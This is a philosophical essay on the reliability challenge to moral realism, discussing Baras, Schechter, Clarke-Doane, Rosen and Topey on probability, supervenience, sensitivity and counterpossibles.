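In Baras's example, two coins match a hundred times in a row, and only some explanations would satisfy us. He imagines someone listing the exact angle, speed and starting position of all two hundred throws. In a sense this explains everything that happened, but it is still too much of a coincidence that all these conditions came together. Or suppose we learn that both coins are slightly weighted and land heads 58.719 per cent of the time. Then they will match on any one toss with probability about 0.515 instead of 0.5. This makes a hundred matches in a row twenty times as likely as before, but the probability is still less than one in 10<sup>28</sup>, and we would go on looking for another explanation.

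Baras concludes that we want what he calls a high probability explanation, which is information about initial conditions that implies the correlation was highly probable. The explanation must also be reasonably probable itself, which is why the list of two hundred throws fails. This requirement accounts for Field's demand for unity, since a few factors are more likely to come together than many independent ones. It also leads to a regress, because we can ask how probable the initial conditions were, and then how probable the conditions behind those were. Baras admits that he can't say where the regress should stop.

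His other account comes from Roger White, who thinks that striking facts need stable explanations. An explanation is stable to the extent that it implies the fact could not easily have been otherwise. For instance, if a coin has two heads, this stably explains why it landed heads a hundred times, because it would have done so however anyone threw it.

Baras argues that realists can expect to have an explanation of either kind. He assumes that our moral beliefs are true, which Field grants, and that basic moral principles are necessary, which most realists accept. He then argues that a realist who can explain her beliefs in one of these two ways has also explained why they match the facts.

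This would not work for contingent facts. Suppose a philosopher believes, out of wishful thinking, that the editors of a yearly anthology will choose her article as one of the ten best, and they do. We have a stable explanation of her belief, since she would have held it in any case, but not of her being right, because the editors could easily have overlooked the article. A necessary fact can't vary, so whatever makes the belief stable also makes the match stable. Baras compares this with learning that one of the two matching coins has two heads. We then only have to explain why the other coin landed heads a hundred times, and the explanation may be different, for example that it is heavily weighted.

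On this view the realist can leave the details to the empirical sciences. She doesn't need an explanation yet, as long as finding one doesn't appear impossible. Baras adds that Enoch's story about survival need not fit our best moral theory, since any evolutionary story would be enough if it made our moral beliefs highly probable.

Enoch disagrees. He has told Baras that he thinks his explanation essentially depends on the process that shaped us having had an intuitively good aim. Baras replies that this condition is easy to meet. If nature "aimed" at giving us the moral beliefs we have, and we think these beliefs are true, we should think this was a very good aim. This reply may make the realist's task too easy, because people with quite different moral beliefs could say the same about theirs.

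### Whether explaining both sides explains the match

An example in Schechter's 2010 paper seems to show that we can explain some facts without explaining what follows from them. Suppose the number of people who took the New York subway was prime on every day in March. We might be able to explain why each person did or didn't take the subway on each day. Together, the facts about who took it entail that the numbers were prime, but it would still be mysterious that they were.

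Baras thinks probability accounts for our reaction. One man took the subway because his car broke down, and one woman stayed away because she was at a conference. Each explanation may make what that person did quite likely. But the probability that everyone did exactly what they did is tiny, and so is the probability of getting only prime numbers in this way. To test Schechter's claim, we would need a case in which the whole pattern of journeys was highly probable, which Baras finds hard to imagine. He concedes that the primes might still seem mysterious in such a case, but doubts that the mystery would be a reason to give up any of our beliefs.

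Schechter has since given a simpler example. An apparently fair coin lands heads a thousand times, and for each toss we know enough about the coin's motion and the air currents to explain why it landed heads. He thinks this gives us a good explanation of the long conjunction that the first toss was heads, the second was heads, and so on, but not of why every toss was heads. He also objects that Baras needs to combine an explanation of the moral truths with an explanation of our beliefs, and that we can't in general explain a combination of facts by explaining each of them.

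This last objection seems weak against the probability account. Baras agrees that we can't generally combine explanations, because the probability of two things together is often lower than the probability of either. But if one of them has probability 1, adding it doesn't lower the probability. The thousand tosses don't clearly count against him either, since he can say that such a varied set of conditions was very unlikely to produce nothing but heads. So the disagreement is mainly about whether making something probable is enough to explain it.

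Schechter thinks that information can make something highly probable without explaining it. Someone who has examined very many snowflakes and found six-fold symmetry in all of them has information that makes it highly probable that all snowflakes have it, but this doesn't explain why they do. Baras's account excludes this case because it requires information about initial conditions, but Schechter replies that Baras gives no reason for this restriction. Schechter thinks that to explain something is to show what it depends on. If so, the history of our moral beliefs explains why we have them but not why they agree with the moral facts, because the agreement also depends on what the facts are.

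Both of Baras's accounts also imply that necessary facts never need explaining, since such facts have probability 1 and could not have been otherwise. But as Schechter notes, mathematicians often look for explanations of striking patterns among necessary facts. In the late 1970s, John McKay noticed that 196,884, which appears in a formula from number theory, is one more than 196,883, which appears in the study of an enormous group of symmetries. Neither number could have been different, but mathematicians still suspected a connection and later found one. Baras takes seriously the worry that necessary facts might be striking coincidences, though he has found no convincing examples to which Field's principle applies. McKay's observation looks like a good candidate, since it gave mathematicians reason to doubt that the two subjects were unrelated.

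### Whether the match is improbable

Many people feel that it would be an enormous coincidence if evolution had given us true beliefs about moral facts that had no effects on us. If this means that it would be very improbable, Clarke-Doane has a short reply. Let p be a basic moral principle, for instance that it is wrong to hurt people just for fun. If p is a necessary truth, its objective probability is presumably 1. The probability that we believe p may also be high, since creatures with our history may have been very likely to end up believing it. Clarke-Doane supposes that it is close to 1, but let us say 0.95. There is no chance that we believe p while p is false, so:

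Pr(p and we believe p) = Pr(we believe p) − Pr(we believe p and p is false) = 0.95 − 0 = 0.95

If p is necessarily true and we have a 0.95 probability of believing it, then the probability that we have a true belief in p is also 0.95, even though nothing connects the belief with the fact. If p were contingent, with a probability of 0.5 whatever we believed, the probability of a true belief would be only 0.475.

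With more principles, the probability of a match depends on how many of them we must believe. Suppose there are twenty necessary principles and we have a 0.95 chance of believing each, independently of the others. We have about a 0.36 chance of believing all twenty, but about a 0.92 chance of believing at least eighteen. Enoch needs only a large enough portion of our beliefs to be true, so a realist of his kind would not worry about the lower figure.

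The calculation shows that if our basic moral beliefs are true and we were very likely to have them, it was not objectively improbable that we would be right, but it doesn't show that they are true. One community might believe that revenge is a duty and another that it is wrong, each with a 0.95 chance of believing what it does. If each assumes that its own principle is a necessary truth, each can conclude that it had a 0.95 chance of being right. But at least one is mistaken, and its principle has a probability of 0, not 1. Clarke-Doane accepts that an answer to Field leaves open whether our basic moral beliefs are true.

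We also can't be sure that we were very likely to have the moral beliefs we have. Baras points out that people disagree deeply about morality and that a person's moral views often change. It seems at least partly an accident that someone has her moral beliefs rather than her neighbour's or her ancestors'. If so, we may not find an explanation that makes her beliefs highly probable, and then we can't use such an explanation to explain why they are true.

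Someone might instead mean epistemic probability, which is how confident a person ought to be given her evidence. In this sense a necessary truth can have a probability well below 1. The thousandth decimal digit of pi is necessarily 9, but someone who has not worked it out or looked it up should be only about 10 per cent confident that it is. Suppose a hypnotist whose favourite digit is 9 makes her believe that the digit is 9. It was then objectively very likely that she would have a true belief about it. But when she finds out about the hypnotist, she should return to about 10 per cent confidence, and Clarke-Doane's calculation gives her no reason not to.

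A debunker could say we are in a similar position. There are a great many coherent moral views, and without relying on our own moral beliefs, we have no reason to expect that evolution would have led us to the true one. Clarke-Doane thinks an appeal to epistemic probability begs the question, because calling our beliefs improbable in this sense amounts to calling them unjustified, which is what the argument was supposed to establish.

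He seems right that debunkers can't simply assume this. But they can argue for it, as we can in the case of the digit. We know that a hypnotist's taste in numbers has nothing to do with pi, and we can set aside the belief he produced and consider the ten possible digits. It is much less clear whether we should set aside all our moral beliefs and consider every coherent moral view in the same way. Baras says his probabilities are meant to represent what we should have expected the world to be like given our background theories, and he worries that this notion is too vague. If those theories include our basic moral principles, we should have expected our moral beliefs to match the moral facts, but if they leave out all our moral beliefs, it is hard to see why we should have.

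## Necessary moral principles and contingent moral verdicts

Clarke-Doane's probability calculation worked because p was a basic moral principle, which, if true, could not have been false. It would not work in the same way for the belief that Hitler was wicked, because Hitler could have gone on painting in Vienna and harmed nobody, and then the belief would have been false.

Whether a belief could have been false also matters when we test it for sensitivity or safety. If it could not have been false, there is no possible world where it is false, so we cannot check what the believer would have thought there. She could have gone wrong only by holding a different belief.

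Philosophers who use these tests therefore often say which moral beliefs they have in mind. In *Explanationism vs Modalism in Debunking (and Theory Choice)*, Bhogal considers beliefs about necessary moral facts, such as that killing people for fun is wrong, and leaves out beliefs like "Robin shouldn't have shouted at Rohan last week", which are partly about the natural world. In *Modal Security*, Clarke-Doane and Baras (2019) call the necessary truths "explanatorily basic". Clarke-Doane explains in *Debunking Arguments* that beliefs in these truths specify the conditions under which something has a moral property.

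### From supervenience to a necessary conditional

The usual reason for thinking there are such necessary truths is that the moral supervenes on the non-moral, meaning that two things cannot differ morally without differing in some other way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supervenience in Ethics* introduces this idea with a bank manager who wrongfully embezzles a client's money. It seems that a second act could not be right if it matched his in every non-moral respect, including how much he stole and how, how far his customers trusted him, what he did with the money and everything that happened as a result. Henry Sidgwick thought that we have to put up with some arbitrary variation in the physical world but cannot accept it in right and wrong.

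We can derive a necessary conditional from this in a few steps:

1. The manager's act is wrong.
2. Let F be the conjunction of all the act's non-moral features. These include its relations to other things, such as its effects and what the manager had promised, and they include the fact that it lacks certain features, for instance that nobody had given him permission.
3. Any possible act that is F is exactly like the manager's act in every non-moral respect.
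4. Any two possible acts that are exactly alike in every non-moral respect are also alike in every moral respect.
5. So any possible act that is F is wrong.

If M stands for being wrong, the conclusion is that, necessarily, for all x, if F(x) then M(x). The manager's embezzlement was contingent, but the conditional would still have been true if he had resisted the temptation.

The fourth step is the claim of supervenience, which has to cover acts in different possible worlds. If it held only within each world, the right acts might be those that maximise happiness in one world and those that satisfy Kant's categorical imperative in another, so our conditional could be true here but false elsewhere. Many philosophers think that fundamental moral principles cannot vary like this, because it would then be a brute fact which principles hold in our world.

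Philosophers also dispute what the moral supervenes on. If goodness just is pleasantness, and two worlds could differ only in how much pleasantness they contain, then they could differ morally without differing non-morally. This need not worry a non-naturalist, who denies that goodness is pleasantness. But she should probably say "non-moral" rather than "natural" in the fourth step, since the actions of gods or ghosts, if there were any, might also make a moral difference.

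### Splitting a verdict in two

Suppose Paul believes that Marta wronged her cousin. When we ask him why, he answers that she lent her cousin 1,000 euros and asked for 1,050 back, and that it is wrong to charge interest. We can set out his reasoning like this:

- Description: what Marta did was to charge interest on a loan.
- Principle: for all x, if x is an act of charging interest on a loan, then x is wrong.
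- Verdict: what Marta did was wrong.

The description contains no moral words. It is contingent, since Marta could have asked for only 1,000 euros, and this makes the verdict contingent too. The principle is necessary if it is true and Paul is right to treat it as basic.

Paul may be wrong about the description. Perhaps the extra 50 euros was for a train ticket that Marta had bought her cousin in the spring, and she charged no interest. Paul could find this out by asking her or looking at her bank statements. Or he may know everything about the loan but be wrong about the principle. For centuries the Church condemned charging interest on loans, and few Christians now agree. Marta's bank statements would not help Paul decide whether the principle is true. Either mistake would take away his reason for the verdict, although the verdict could still be true for another reason, for instance if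 Marta had promised not to ask for more than she lent.

Some realists think the moral facts themselves divide in the same way. According to Gideon Rosen's *Scanlon's modal metaphysics* (2017), T. M. Scanlon holds that contingent non-normative facts and pure normative principles together explain particular facts about what people have reason to do. Rosen's *What is a Moral Law?* (2017) explores a similar view, on which an act is wrong because of its non-normative features together with a general moral law.

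The split shows where the reliability challenge is hard to answer. Paul learned of the loan through ordinary causes, and nobody thinks non-naturalism makes that mysterious. The non-naturalist has trouble explaining how Paul could come to be right about the principle. Verdicts also do better than principles when we test for sensitivity, because if Marta had not acted wrongly, this would presumably have been because she did something else.

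### Principles that nobody believes

The principle we derived from supervenience is much longer than the one Paul holds. F has to include every non-moral feature of the manager's act, such as the colour of his shoes and the number of coins in the vault. Relations count too, so F may include more or less the whole history of the world. Clarke-Doane and Baras allow that F may be an infinitely long conjunction. Nobody could take in a conditional like that, so nobody believes one. It would also be of little use, since only one act might ever fit the description, and we couldn't learn from it that the theft mattered and the shoes didn't.

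So supervenience supplies necessary moral truths, but they aren't the ones that people believe. It does not show that there are any short principles without exceptions. Jonathan Dancy, a leading particularist, denies that morality depends on such principles. Yet *Naturalism and Normativity* quotes him accepting that whatever is exactly like a given thing in natural respects must share its moral properties. Joseph Raz thinks that supervenience is irrelevant to the dispute between particularists and their opponents. He also claims that we have no reason to believe in supervenience, because it explains nothing, and Roberts (2023) defends this second claim in *The Truth in 'The Truth in Particularism'*. But one can accept Raz's first claim and still believe in supervenience.

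Perhaps we can get shorter necessary truths by adding something to supervenience. Zangwill (2018), in *Brutalist Non-naturalism and Hume's Principle*, separates the question of why promise-breaking is wrong from that of why, given that it is wrong, it is necessarily wrong, and uses supervenience to answer the second. This seems right if we already know that breaking a promise is enough to make an act wrong, whatever else is true. But knowing only that every broken promise so far has been wrong isn't enough. Suppose every promise ever broken did some harm. Supervenience implies that acts exactly like those would also be wrong, but it leaves open whether breaking a promise that no longer mattered to anybody would be wrong.

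"Lying is wrong" has similar problems. If it means that every lie is wrong, it is false, at least if we may lie to keep a surprise party secret. If it means that most lies are wrong, it may well be true, but it is contingent, because it depends on what people lie about. In a society where people lied only about surprise parties, most lies would be fine. W. D. Ross thought that there is always something to be said against a lie, even when there is more to be said for it. This may be a necessary truth, though Dancy would deny it, since he thinks that a feature which counts against one act can count in favour of another. Even if Ross is right, his principle may not be basic, since lying may be bad only because it betrays people's trust.

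Whether a principle is basic matters little for modal tests. Whatever follows from a necessary truth is also necessary, so a principle that people believe can be necessary even if it rests on a deeper one. "Killing people for fun is wrong" may be an example. It is short enough for people to believe, and because it mentions the killer's motive, it is hard to think of an exception.

The challenge is therefore best directed at beliefs like this one. It also applies to contingent moral generalisations, but only in part, because we can split them as we split Paul's verdict. Someone who thinks that most lies are wrong has ordinary empirical beliefs about what most lies do to people and a further belief that doing this to them is wrong. The realist has to explain how this person could be right about the further belief.

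This assumes that there is a further belief, and sometimes there may not be. Many people judge particular cases with confidence but couldn't state a principle that covers them. If we set aside what such a person believes about the non-moral facts, we may be left only with a tendency to call some acts wrong and not others. We can still ask Field's question about how this tendency comes to agree with the moral facts, but it is less clear that the realist can answer by appealing to necessity. We could say that when she condemns an act, she also believes that any act like it in the respects she has noticed would be wrong. But an act could be like it in those respects and still not be wrong, because of something she hasn't noticed. In that case her belief is not a necessary truth, even if no such act ever takes place.

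### Metaphysical and normative necessity

So far "necessary" has meant "true in every possible world", which philosophers call metaphysical necessity. A common example is that gold atoms have 79 protons. People had to discover this, but a substance made of other atoms wouldn't be gold. Philosophers usually think the laws of nature are necessary only in a weaker sense. Given our laws, nothing can travel faster than light, but other possible worlds may have different laws.

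Kit Fine thinks that morality has its own kind of necessity. He traces necessity to three separate sources: the identity of things, the natural order and the normative order (quoted in the blog post *Fine's Harmless Modal Pluralism*). Rosen develops this idea in *What is normative necessity?* (2020). He calls a claim normatively necessary if it would have been true no matter how the non-normative facts had been. If it is normatively necessary that killing people for fun is wrong, it would have been wrong even if everyone had approved of it or the laws of physics had been different. But there might be a possible world exactly like ours in every non-normative respect where killing people for fun isn't wrong.

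Vogelmann (2023), in *Robust Ethical Realism, Necessary Truths and the Miracle of Morality*, imagines a world that differs from ours only in that people have reason to do whatever they would decide to do after deliberating well. Some people in it would kill a stranger for money even after deliberating perfectly, so they have no reason not to. We seem able to conceive of this world without misunderstanding any of the words. A realist who thinks it is impossible can reply that people who don't know what water is can conceive of water that isn't H2O. But this reply seems to commit her to the view that it is part of the nature of reasons that we have a reason not to kill for money.

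Rosen argues that a non-naturalist cannot hold this sort of view about moral properties. In Vogelmann's reconstruction, the argument starts from Fine's account of metaphysical necessity, on which the metaphysically necessary truths are those that follow from the natures of things. If the moral supervenes on the non-moral with metaphysical necessity, then it is metaphysically necessary that an act is wrong if and only if it fits a description on a list of complete non-moral descriptions, one for every possible wrong act. On Fine's account, this must follow from the nature of wrongness together with the natures of the non-moral features. Rosen also assumes that whatever follows from several natures together follows from what each contributes separately. So the nature of wrongness must by itself contribute a condition, stated in non-moral terms, that all and only wrong acts meet. That would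 be a definition of wrongness in non-moral terms, and non-naturalists deny that there is one.

Vogelmann thinks this is a strong argument but not a proof. A non-naturalist could say that no normative property has a non-normative definition of its own, but that the natures of all of them together settle which acts are wrong. Rosen finds this possibility bizarre. The non-naturalist could also reject Fine's account of metaphysical necessity at the start, as many philosophers would. But Vogelmann thinks she can't take it for granted that moral principles are metaphysically necessary.

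Rosen's alternative also has a problem, because if a world just like ours could have had different moral principles, there seems to be no explanation of why ours has the ones it does. This is close to the arbitrary variation that Sidgwick thought we could not accept.

Our moral reasoning would not have to change if Rosen is right. When someone asks whether a human could jump ten metres high, we say no without wondering whether the laws of nature could have been different. Similarly, we can take our moral principles for granted when we ask whether it would be wrong to do something that nobody has done.

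But Vogelmann thinks contingent principles would leave the realist with a new coincidence. The principles might have given no value to persons, and persons might never have existed, yet persons do exist and have value. He compares this with believing that human beings appeared on Earth fully formed and happened to find food, water and air there. This coincidence is between what has value and what exists, so explaining why our moral beliefs are true would not remove it. However, it is less striking than two coins landing the same way a hundred times, because if the principles had given value to something else, that might have existed too.

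If basic principles are metaphysically contingent, it also makes sense to ask what we would have believed had they been different. What we believe is a non-normative fact about us, so in a world that differs from ours only in its moral principles, we would have the same moral beliefs, which is a difficulty for the realist. Clarke-Doane and Baras mention Fine and Rosen in a footnote, and they argue only that beliefs in absolutely necessary truths are automatically sensitive.

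Safety depends less on which kind of necessity moral principles have. If killing people for fun would have been wrong however the non-normative facts had turned out, then it could not easily have been right, even if it is right in some remote possible world. For a similar reason, a realist who agrees with Rosen might still assign basic principles an objective probability of 1, as we might assign to a law of nature. But she would have to argue for this, since she could no longer say that the principles are true in every possible world.

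## Sensitivity and the problem of necessary truths

Field complained in 2005 that we would have had the same mathematical beliefs even if the mathematical truths had been different, and many debunkers say the same about morality. Philosophers usually make this precise by starting from a condition on knowledge that Robert Nozick proposed in *Philosophical Explanations* (1981). In its simplest form, the condition is that a person knows something only if she would not have believed it had it been false. Anna meets the condition if she believes it is raining because she sees the rain through her window, since on a dry day she would have seen a dry street. She fails it if she believes it because of her horoscope, since she would have believed it on a dry day too. According to Becker and Black, who edited a volume on the condition, Fred Dretske and Goldman had already put forward versions of the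 idea in the 1970s.

Nozick saw that the simple form is too strict. A grandmother sees that her grandson is well when he visits. Had he been ill, the family would have told her he was well to spare her the worry, so she would have believed it either way. But she surely knows that he is well, because she can see him. Nozick therefore held the method fixed, so that a belief is sensitive if, had it been false, the believer would not have held it by the method she actually used. The grandmother's belief meets this condition, because if her grandson had been ill and she had looked at him, she would not have thought he was well. It is often unclear what counts as the same method, and Clarke-Doane and Baras know of no settled account.

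Melchior (2021) lists several standard objections to sensitivity as a condition on knowledge, including that it rules out knowledge by induction and that it lets people know one thing without knowing what follows from it. But a debunker can claim that we lose our justification for a belief when we learn that it is insensitive, without claiming that knowledge requires sensitivity. Joyce's pill seems to work in this way. It would have made you believe that Napoleon lost at Waterloo even if he had won, and this seems to be why learning that you took it undermines your justification for the belief.

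### Joyce's world without moral requirements

In *The Myth of Morality* (2001), Joyce asks us to suppose that the actual world contains categorical requirements, which bind people whatever they want. He thinks that moral claims can be true only if such requirements exist. People in this world will tend to make moral judgements because of natural selection. If we suppose instead that the actual world contains no such requirements, people will still tend to make the same judgements, for the same reason. Clarke-Doane quotes a similar passage from Michael Ruse, who in 1986 imagined two worlds that differ only in that one has an objective morality, and said that people in both would think and act in the same ways.

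Clarke-Doane and Baras point out that Joyce isn't strictly concerned with sensitivity, though it is natural to read these passages as saying that our moral beliefs are insensitive. Sensitivity is a feature of individual beliefs, whereas Joyce supposes that there are no moral requirements at all and asks what we would have believed then. He seems to want our moral beliefs to follow the moral facts however those facts might have differed, and Field's wording suggests a similar demand about mathematics.

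Perception does not meet this demand either. Suppose Anna sees her keys on the kitchen table. If they had not been there, they would have been in her coat, and she would have seen an empty table, so her belief is sensitive. But suppose there had been no physical objects of the kind we take ourselves to see. In the nearest world like that, something is presumably deceiving her, and she would still believe that her keys were on the table. (Philosophers who think that what we can believe depends on what we have causal contact with may dispute this.) Yet few people would conclude that Anna should stop trusting her eyes.

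The demand also doesn't fit what Field says elsewhere. He accepts that full-blooded platonism answers his challenge. But Mark Balaguer, who defends that view, concedes that the physical world would have been exactly as it is even if there had never been any mathematical objects. Our brains, and presumably our mathematical beliefs, would then have been the same. Clarke-Doane concludes that the reasonable demand is for each belief, taken individually, to be sensitive.

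### Why beliefs in necessary truths pass the test

Suppose that killing people for fun is wrong, that this is a necessary truth, and that we believe it. We can show that the belief is sensitive without knowing anything about where it came from. In *Realism, reliability, and epistemic possibility* (2020), Topey sets out the rule that makes this possible, which is part of the standard account of conditionals about what would have happened. The argument goes as follows:

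1. The belief is sensitive if this conditional is true: had killing people for fun not been wrong, we would not have believed, by the same method, that it was.
2. A conditional of the form "had A been so, B would have been so" is true if B holds in the nearest possible worlds where A holds. It is also true if there are no possible worlds where A holds.
3. Because it is necessary that killing people for fun is wrong, there are no possible worlds where it isn't wrong.
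4. So the conditional in the first step is true, and the belief is sensitive.

Philosophers call such a conditional vacuously true, because there are no worlds against which to check it. David Lewis wrote that believing a necessary truth "is an infallible method of being right", whatever the subject and however one came to believe it. People often credit Lewis with the argument above, though Topey doubts that he had it in mind.

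The same rule also makes Joyce's claim vacuously true, since "Had killing people for fun not been wrong, we would still have believed that it was" has the same impossible antecedent. On this account, a debunker who asserts the claim is right, but he is wrong to infer that our belief is insensitive, because the conditional that sensitivity requires is also true.

The argument shows only that the belief is sensitive if it is true. If someone falsely believes that revenge is a duty, the nearest world where her belief is false is the actual one, and she holds it there, so her belief is not sensitive. But Field and the debunkers who follow him grant that our beliefs are true, so they can't raise this objection.

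Debunkers might still object that they never granted that moral principles are necessary. Clarke-Doane replies that they have typically allowed this, and that our belief that the principles are necessary has much the same standing as our belief that they are true. A debunking argument would be much less interesting if it worked only after we gave up the belief that the principles are necessary. This seems a fair reply to debunkers, but not everyone thinks that moral principles are necessary. Hattiangadi (2020), in *Moral supervenience*, argues from what we can conceive that the moral does not supervene on the natural at all. A realist who agrees with Rosen that some possible worlds differ from ours only in their basic moral principles can't use the argument from necessity either.

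### Why verdicts pass too

Verdicts such as "Hitler was wicked" are contingent, so we can ask whether we would still have believed them had they been false. Clarke-Doane uses the example of Bush's invasion of Iraq, supposing that it was wrong. Had it not been wrong, the non-moral facts would have been different (for instance, Iraq might have been about to attack), and we would have judged the invasion differently.

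This holds even if basic moral principles are contingent. If the kettle had not boiled this morning, that would have been because nobody switched it on, not because water had a different boiling point. Similarly, worlds where Bush acted differently are presumably nearer than worlds where he did the same thing but different moral principles made it permissible. Joyce can say what we would have believed in the more distant worlds, but those worlds don't affect whether our belief that he acted wrongly is sensitive.

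But not every true verdict is sensitive. Suppose it is all right to charge interest, but Marta had promised her cousin not to ask for more than she lent. Paul knows nothing about the promise and condemns her for charging interest. His verdict that she acted wrongly is true, since she broke her promise. But if she had made no promise, she would have done nothing wrong, and Paul would still have condemned her. His verdict is insensitive because he is responding to the wrong feature of what she did. So when we say that our verdicts are mostly sensitive, we assume that we respond to the features that actually make acts wrong. The realist may assume this in answering Field, but this is exactly what a debunker finds mysterious.

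### Conditionals with impossible antecedents

Sensitivity to necessary truths seems too easy to get. By the argument above, the woman in the earlier example, who was hypnotised into believing that the thousandth decimal digit of pi is 9, has a sensitive belief, and so does a mathematician who has worked the digit out. But we want to say that if the digit had been 4, the mathematician would have got 4, while the hypnotised woman would still have believed that it was 9.

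Counterpossibles are conditionals about what would be true if something impossible were true. Field thought that some of them are plainly informative. The axiom of choice implies that, given any collection of non-empty sets, we can pick one member from each. Most mathematicians accept it, and if it is true, it is presumably necessary. Yet Field thinks we can still say sensible things about what would follow if it were false. For example, there would be two infinite sets, neither of which was at least as large as the other. Topey cites a less technical example from Liggins, in which Pierre spends his life trying to prove a conjecture that someone then proves false. It seems obvious that Pierre would have been happy if he had proved the conjecture, even though he could not possibly have done so.

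Timothy Williamson and others still hold that all counterpossibles are vacuously true. Topey doesn't think we can refute this view just by citing such examples, because the way we talk about the impossible may be incoherent. He thinks anyone who wants to use counterpossibles should explain how they work and why they matter to the reliability challenge.

Philosophers such as Daniel Nolan and Graham Priest have shown how we might use impossible worlds to evaluate conditionals with impossible antecedents. If we think of possible worlds as complete descriptions of how things might be, we can add descriptions of how things could not be. In a possible world, "it is raining and it is cold" is true only if both of its parts are. In an impossible world, we can assign truth and falsity to each sentence separately, so this sentence can be true while "it is raining" is false. We then apply the usual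 rule to all the worlds, possible and impossible, so a conditional is true if its consequent holds in the nearest worlds where its antecedent holds.

Appealing to impossible worlds doesn't by itself settle which counterpossibles are true, because that depends on which impossible worlds are nearest to the actual world. In some impossible worlds cruelty is permissible and we condemn it, in others it is permissible and we approve of it, and in others it is permissible and we do both.

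### Which impossible worlds are nearest

Let "cruelty" mean hurting people for fun, and consider three worlds:

- In the first, everything in nature is as it is here, including our evolution and our brains, but cruelty is permissible.
- In the second, cruelty is permissible and our ancestors evolved to approve of it.
- In the third, nobody is able to feel pain.

"Had cruelty been permissible, we would still have condemned it" is true if the nearest worlds where cruelty is permissible are those that share our world's natural facts and where we still condemn it. Those worlds are nearest only if likeness in natural facts counts for more than agreement between our moral beliefs and the moral facts. A world where cruelty is permissible and we believe it is would preserve that agreement, but it would differ from ours in what we believe.

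Topey notes that there is no single correct way to weigh these likenesses. Even for possible worlds, the weights depend on what matters in the context. But the non-naturalist has a reason to think that the first world is nearer than the second. On her view moral facts have no effects, so a change in them would not by itself have changed how our ancestors evolved. Similarly, when we ask what would have happened if Anna's alarm had not rung, we hold fixed whatever the alarm doesn't affect, such as the weather.

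The third possible world might seem even closer. But in *Debunking, Supervenience, and Hume's Principle*, Leng argues that we can't conceive of the moral facts being different without also conceiving of some difference in nature. She relies on Michael Smith's claim that anyone who uses moral concepts properly accepts that possible worlds alike in nature are alike morally. People who agree about all the natural facts can disagree about what is wrong, but Leng thinks this shows only that we can conceive of the moral facts differing from what we think they are. It doesn't show that we can conceive of them differing from what they actually are while nature stays the same. Street had imagined a world where our children's lives are worthless. Leng replies that the children there might have to be unable to suffer or to act, and that we can't assume evolution would have given us the same attitudes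 towards them.

Leng admits that we can't tell from supervenience which natural facts would have to differ if the moral facts did. The difference might be in the spin of some distant particle, which could not have affected our evolution. She claims only that debunkers have to show more than they had thought.

Her reply seems better suited to claims like "our children's lives matter" than to basic moral principles. If nobody could feel pain, nobody would hurt anyone for fun, but it would not follow that hurting people for fun was permissible. So the third world contains no permissible cruelty. For the principle that hurting people for fun is wrong to be false, someone must hurt people for fun and do nothing wrong. If something else in nature must also differ, it could just as well be the distant particle, and then we would still condemn cruelty.

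Realists about mathematics can reply that if the laws of physics rely on mathematics, different mathematical facts would have led to different physical results. Field considered this reply, and Leng argues similarly about arithmetic. Our concept of number ties facts about numbers to facts about how many things there are, so if 1 + 1 had been 0, one lion behind one bush and another behind the next would have made no lions. Believing that 1 + 1 = 2 would then have been of no use to our ancestors. A moral non-naturalist cannot argue this way, because she does not think that the laws of nature rely on moral facts. So if we admit impossible worlds, she should probably concede that we would have condemned cruelty even if it had been permissible.

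### Atoms arranged like cars

Clarke-Doane is willing to concede this, but he denies that it undermines our moral beliefs, because the same is true of beliefs that nobody in this debate wants to give up. One example is the belief that atoms arranged as they are in a car compose a car. Some metaphysicians deny this because they think there are only the atoms, and no further thing that the atoms make up. If they are wrong, our belief is presumably a necessary truth. But even if, impossibly, the atoms had not composed a car, light would have bounced off them in the same way, and we would still have believed that there was a car. So if insensitivity of this kind undermines our belief that cruelty is wrong, it also undermines our belief about what atoms compose. Clarke-Doane adds that our belief that we are sitting in a car would then presumably be undermined too.

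Street appeals to what is conceivable instead of impossible worlds, saying that, as far as our concepts go, the normative truths might have been anything. Clarke-Doane gives her the same reply, with rocks as his example. The reply is awkward for her because she says her argument does not threaten our beliefs about fires, predators and cliffs.

One might say that cars are a special case because "car" is just our word for atoms arranged in a certain way, so there is nothing further to be right or wrong about. Many people will find this plausible, and a non-naturalist can't say anything like it about "wrong", since she thinks an act's wrongness is something beyond its natural features. But the metaphysicians who deny that there are cars seem to understand the word and to disagree with us about something. If their view is intelligible, we can ask what we would have believed had it been true.

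A debunker could also accept the result and stop believing in cars. She could still believe in atoms arranged like cars and drive to work as before. But she could no longer claim to have found a problem for moral realism that realism about everyday objects doesn't share.

The debunker could also question whether undermining the belief about composition undermines the belief that one is sitting in a car. That step assumes that if a belief is undermined, so are the beliefs that depend on it. Clarke-Doane admits that someone might deny this. Defenders of sensitivity are the most likely to, since a standard objection to their view is that it allows someone to know a thing without knowing what follows from it. If you had not been in a car, you would have been on a bicycle, and you would have noticed. So your belief that you are in a car is sensitive, and perhaps it survives even if the belief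 about composition does not. But a debunker who says this has to treat moral beliefs the same way. Our belief that the invasion of Iraq was wrong is sensitive, so it might also survive even if the principle behind it does not. Many of our moral beliefs would then survive, and most debunkers want to undermine them all.

Some beliefs about contingent matters are also insensitive, yet we have no reason to give them up. Roger White describes a juror who has heard overwhelming evidence that the defendant is guilty and believes that nobody framed him by planting all of it. If someone had, the evidence would have looked the same and she would still have believed that nobody had. This gives her no reason to doubt the verdict. Together with the cars, this case suggests that learning that a belief is insensitive isn't always enough to undermine it. But we would not want to defend the hypnotised woman's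 belief about pi in the same way, so we can't yet conclude that counterpossibles never matter.

### What might turn out to be true

Topey thinks we should consider epistemically possible worlds, the ways things might turn out to be for all we know, instead of metaphysically possible ones. When we ask for an explanation of our reliability, he says, we want to know that we were not right just by luck, and that we have picked out the way things really are from all these possibilities. On his broad definition, if we are not absolutely certain of something, there are epistemically possible worlds where it is false. Nobody can reasonably be absolutely certain of a moral principle, since new evidence could always show that we made a mistake. So there are epistemically possible worlds where cruelty is permissible, even if there are no metaphysically possible ones.

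We sometimes reason about such worlds outside philosophy. A doctor sees a patient convulsing and thinks that if he had taken arsenic, he would be convulsing, and that nothing else would explain it. She is using the conditional to find out what has actually happened. To test moral beliefs in this way, Topey includes worlds that we have ruled out only by looking or by introspection. Without them, it seems we couldn't run the test, because we already know that we condemn cruelty, and so every world that might turn out to be ours is one where we condemn it. We ask, roughly, how things would seem to us if some hypothesis turned out to be true.

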